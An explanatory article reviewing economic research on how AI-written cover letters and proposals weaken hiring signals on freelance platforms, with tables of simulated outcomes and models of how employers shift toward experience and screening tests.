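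The correlation may also be negative. Qian and Yu cite evidence that AI helps less able writers and weaker applicants the most. Reports would then be even less useful than in their model. The employer couldn't benefit by preferring low scores, since anyone can easily write a worse letter. So a negative correlation, unlike a positive one, probably doesn't threaten the case for relying on the record.

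### Cover letters before and after AI

Employers on Freelancer.com used to get useful information from applicants' written proposals. A typical employer receives about 60 applications within a few minutes, as Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Each application contains a short proposal and a price. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the site's market for coding jobs, using a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it.

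Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker who got the job would complete it. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to involve less effort.

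To find out what this means for hiring, Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market from the earlier data. The correlation between a proposal's tailoring and its author's ability was 0.55. They then simulated a market in which workers could compete only on price and visible characteristics such as reputation.

| Outcome | Change when letters tell employers nothing |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
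| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs that employers fill | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gains | −4% |
| Employers' total gains | up by less than 1% |
| Total gains | −1% |

Selection gets much worse, but the total loss is small because employers pay less and workers no longer spend time on letters. The simulation assumes that letters become completely useless, and it leaves out AI's other effects on the market, such as making workers more productive.

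It also suggests that hiring by record alone may be a poor way to find able workers, even if it is the best rule available when reports are useless. Visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability.

### What employers did instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of the AI tool on the same site in more detail. They used 5.8 million applications for 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

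To estimate the tool's effect, the researchers compared 3,853 workers who had access with 14,395 who didn't, before and after the launch. Access increased tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool increased it by 1.31. Workers with access applied for far more jobs, but the two groups' letters had been about equally well tailored before the launch. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, and the estimate assumes that its effect had settled by the time the tool launched.

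The gap between good and bad letters narrowed because workers who had written the most generic letters improved the most. Access to the tool had only about half the usual effect for a worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better tailored than average. About 47% of workers with access used the tool for fewer than a tenth of their applications, while about 26% used it for more than nine tenths.

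Both kinds of change seem to have happened in this market at once. Letters became more alike, while the effort behind a good one varied more, because some workers generated theirs with a click and others still wrote their own. I expect the differences in effort to shrink as more people use such tools, leaving letters that all look much the same.

Employers reacted quickly. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that employers start with applicants) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 51% among employers who had recently hired on the site and by 28% among those who hadn't. Reputation, a score based on past jobs and reviews, became 22% more important for callbacks, though not for offers.

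The link between tailoring and callbacks also fell by 36% for letters that workers wrote without the tool, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Honest writers therefore lost part of the benefit of their effort, because employers couldn't be sure who had written their own letters. Some letters written without the tool may have come from other AI tools, which the data can't show. These figures compare the market before and after the launch, with no comparison group of employers unaffected by AI, so they don't isolate the tool's effect.

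The tool may not have helped its users much. Access increased callbacks by about 5%, but Cui and colleagues call this result suggestive because it doesn't hold up under their checks. They found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed. These results don't necessarily contradict Galdin and Silbert's simulation, because employers in 2023 could still learn something from letters and could fall back on reputation. The share of completed jobs also doesn't measure how good the work was.

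Editing may be turning into a new signal. Workers who had previously written better letters spent longer revising the AI's drafts. When the same worker spent an extra 3.2 minutes editing, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of only 0.44%. This doesn't show that editing wins jobs, because workers may take more care over the jobs that suit them best.

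### When writing help makes selection better

Better writing isn't always gaming. A good programmer who writes badly may lose a job to a worse programmer who writes well, and writing help could correct this. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, studied an older kind of tool that mainly corrects spelling and grammar. According to Qian and Yu's summary, the tool increased hiring by making résumés clearer. Cui and colleagues add that employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired.

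The difference may arise because a spelling checker removes mistakes but leaves the applicant to decide what to say, while a tool that reads the job post and writes the whole letter also supplies the evidence of interest and understanding that employers were looking for.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) show in a model that AI can increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes, depending on how much it helps experts compared with everyone else. Suppose experts' applications deserve 70 points and non-experts' deserve 50, and an evaluator's rating of each is typically off by 10 points in either direction.

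| Effect of AI | Experts | Non-experts | Chance of rating the non-expert higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70 | 50 | 8% |
| Helps experts more | 90 | 60 | 2% |
| Helps non-experts more | 90 | 85 | 36% |

AI could widen the gap between experts and non-experts, because an expert may know what to ask the tool for and notice when its answer is wrong. If the tool supplies the expertise itself, the gap shrinks. Researchers tested which happens in hiring and start-up investing experiments. According to Columbia Business School, AI made evaluators 4% to 9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. In theory, evaluators could have lost this ability entirely.

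In two field experiments on cover letters, *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) found that language models improved letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't bring applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters. The models also reduced grammatical errors, but their longer words made the text harder to read. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on high-quality letters that people had written themselves. This helps applicants who write their own letters only if recruiters can recognise that a letter was written without AI.

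### Good candidates without experience

When letters lose value, employers rely more on experience, which harms people who have none. Ashlagi, Johari and colleagues (2026) model this in *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* Applicants differ in experience and in whether they are a good match for the job. The firm sees each applicant's experience and a noisy application, then decides whom to evaluate properly, for example in an interview. The model assumes that applications become less informative as AI spreads, whereas applicants in Qian and Yu's model choose how much to game.

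In a made-up example, half of experienced applicants and a fifth of inexperienced ones are good matches. An interview shows whether an applicant is a good match, but it costs the firm 30% of what a good recruit is worth to it, so the firm only interviews people with at least a 30% chance of being a good match. Before AI, 80% of good matches and 20% of bad ones send a strong letter. With AI, those shares rise to 90% and 80%.

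| Applicant | Chance of a good match before AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, strong letter | 80% | 53% |
| Experienced, weak letter | 20% | 33% |
| Inexperienced, strong letter | 50% | 22% |
| Inexperienced, weak letter | 6% | 11% |

Before AI, the firm interviews everyone with a strong letter, including 80% of the inexperienced applicants who would be good matches. With AI, it interviews every applicant with experience and no others. It does this because a strong letter from a newcomer is now weaker evidence of a good match, not because the firm is irrational or prejudiced.

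The firm may still interview too few people from society's point of view. In *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？*, a Chinese-language summary, 冷眸 (2026) reports that Ashlagi and colleagues find that a firm sets its bar for evaluating applicants too high because it ignores what they gain from a job. If a well-matched applicant in the example gains half as much as the firm, an interview is worth its cost to society whenever the chance of a good match is above 20%. Inexperienced applicants with strong letters have a 22% chance, but the firm doesn't interview them. 冷眸 also warns that if employers hire only experienced people, there may be fewer junior jobs where newcomers could gain experience.

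Ashlagi and colleagues suggest adding a cheap test between the application and the full evaluation. Suppose the firm gives inexperienced applicants with strong letters a short test that costs it 0.05, and that 80% of good matches and 20% of bad ones pass. Those who pass have a 53% chance of being a good match, so they are worth interviewing. The firm makes a small net gain, and 72% of the good matches without experience now get an interview, almost as many as before AI.

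Software could conduct such a test. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then judged the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. They were also more likely to start work and stay, and those hired were no less productive than other recruits. The AI's interviews were more consistent and seem to have drawn out more useful information.

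But applicants may learn to game the new test too. If AI help let 60% of bad matches pass instead of 20%, an inexperienced applicant who passed would have only a 27% chance of being a good match, and the firm would go back to interviewing only people with experience.
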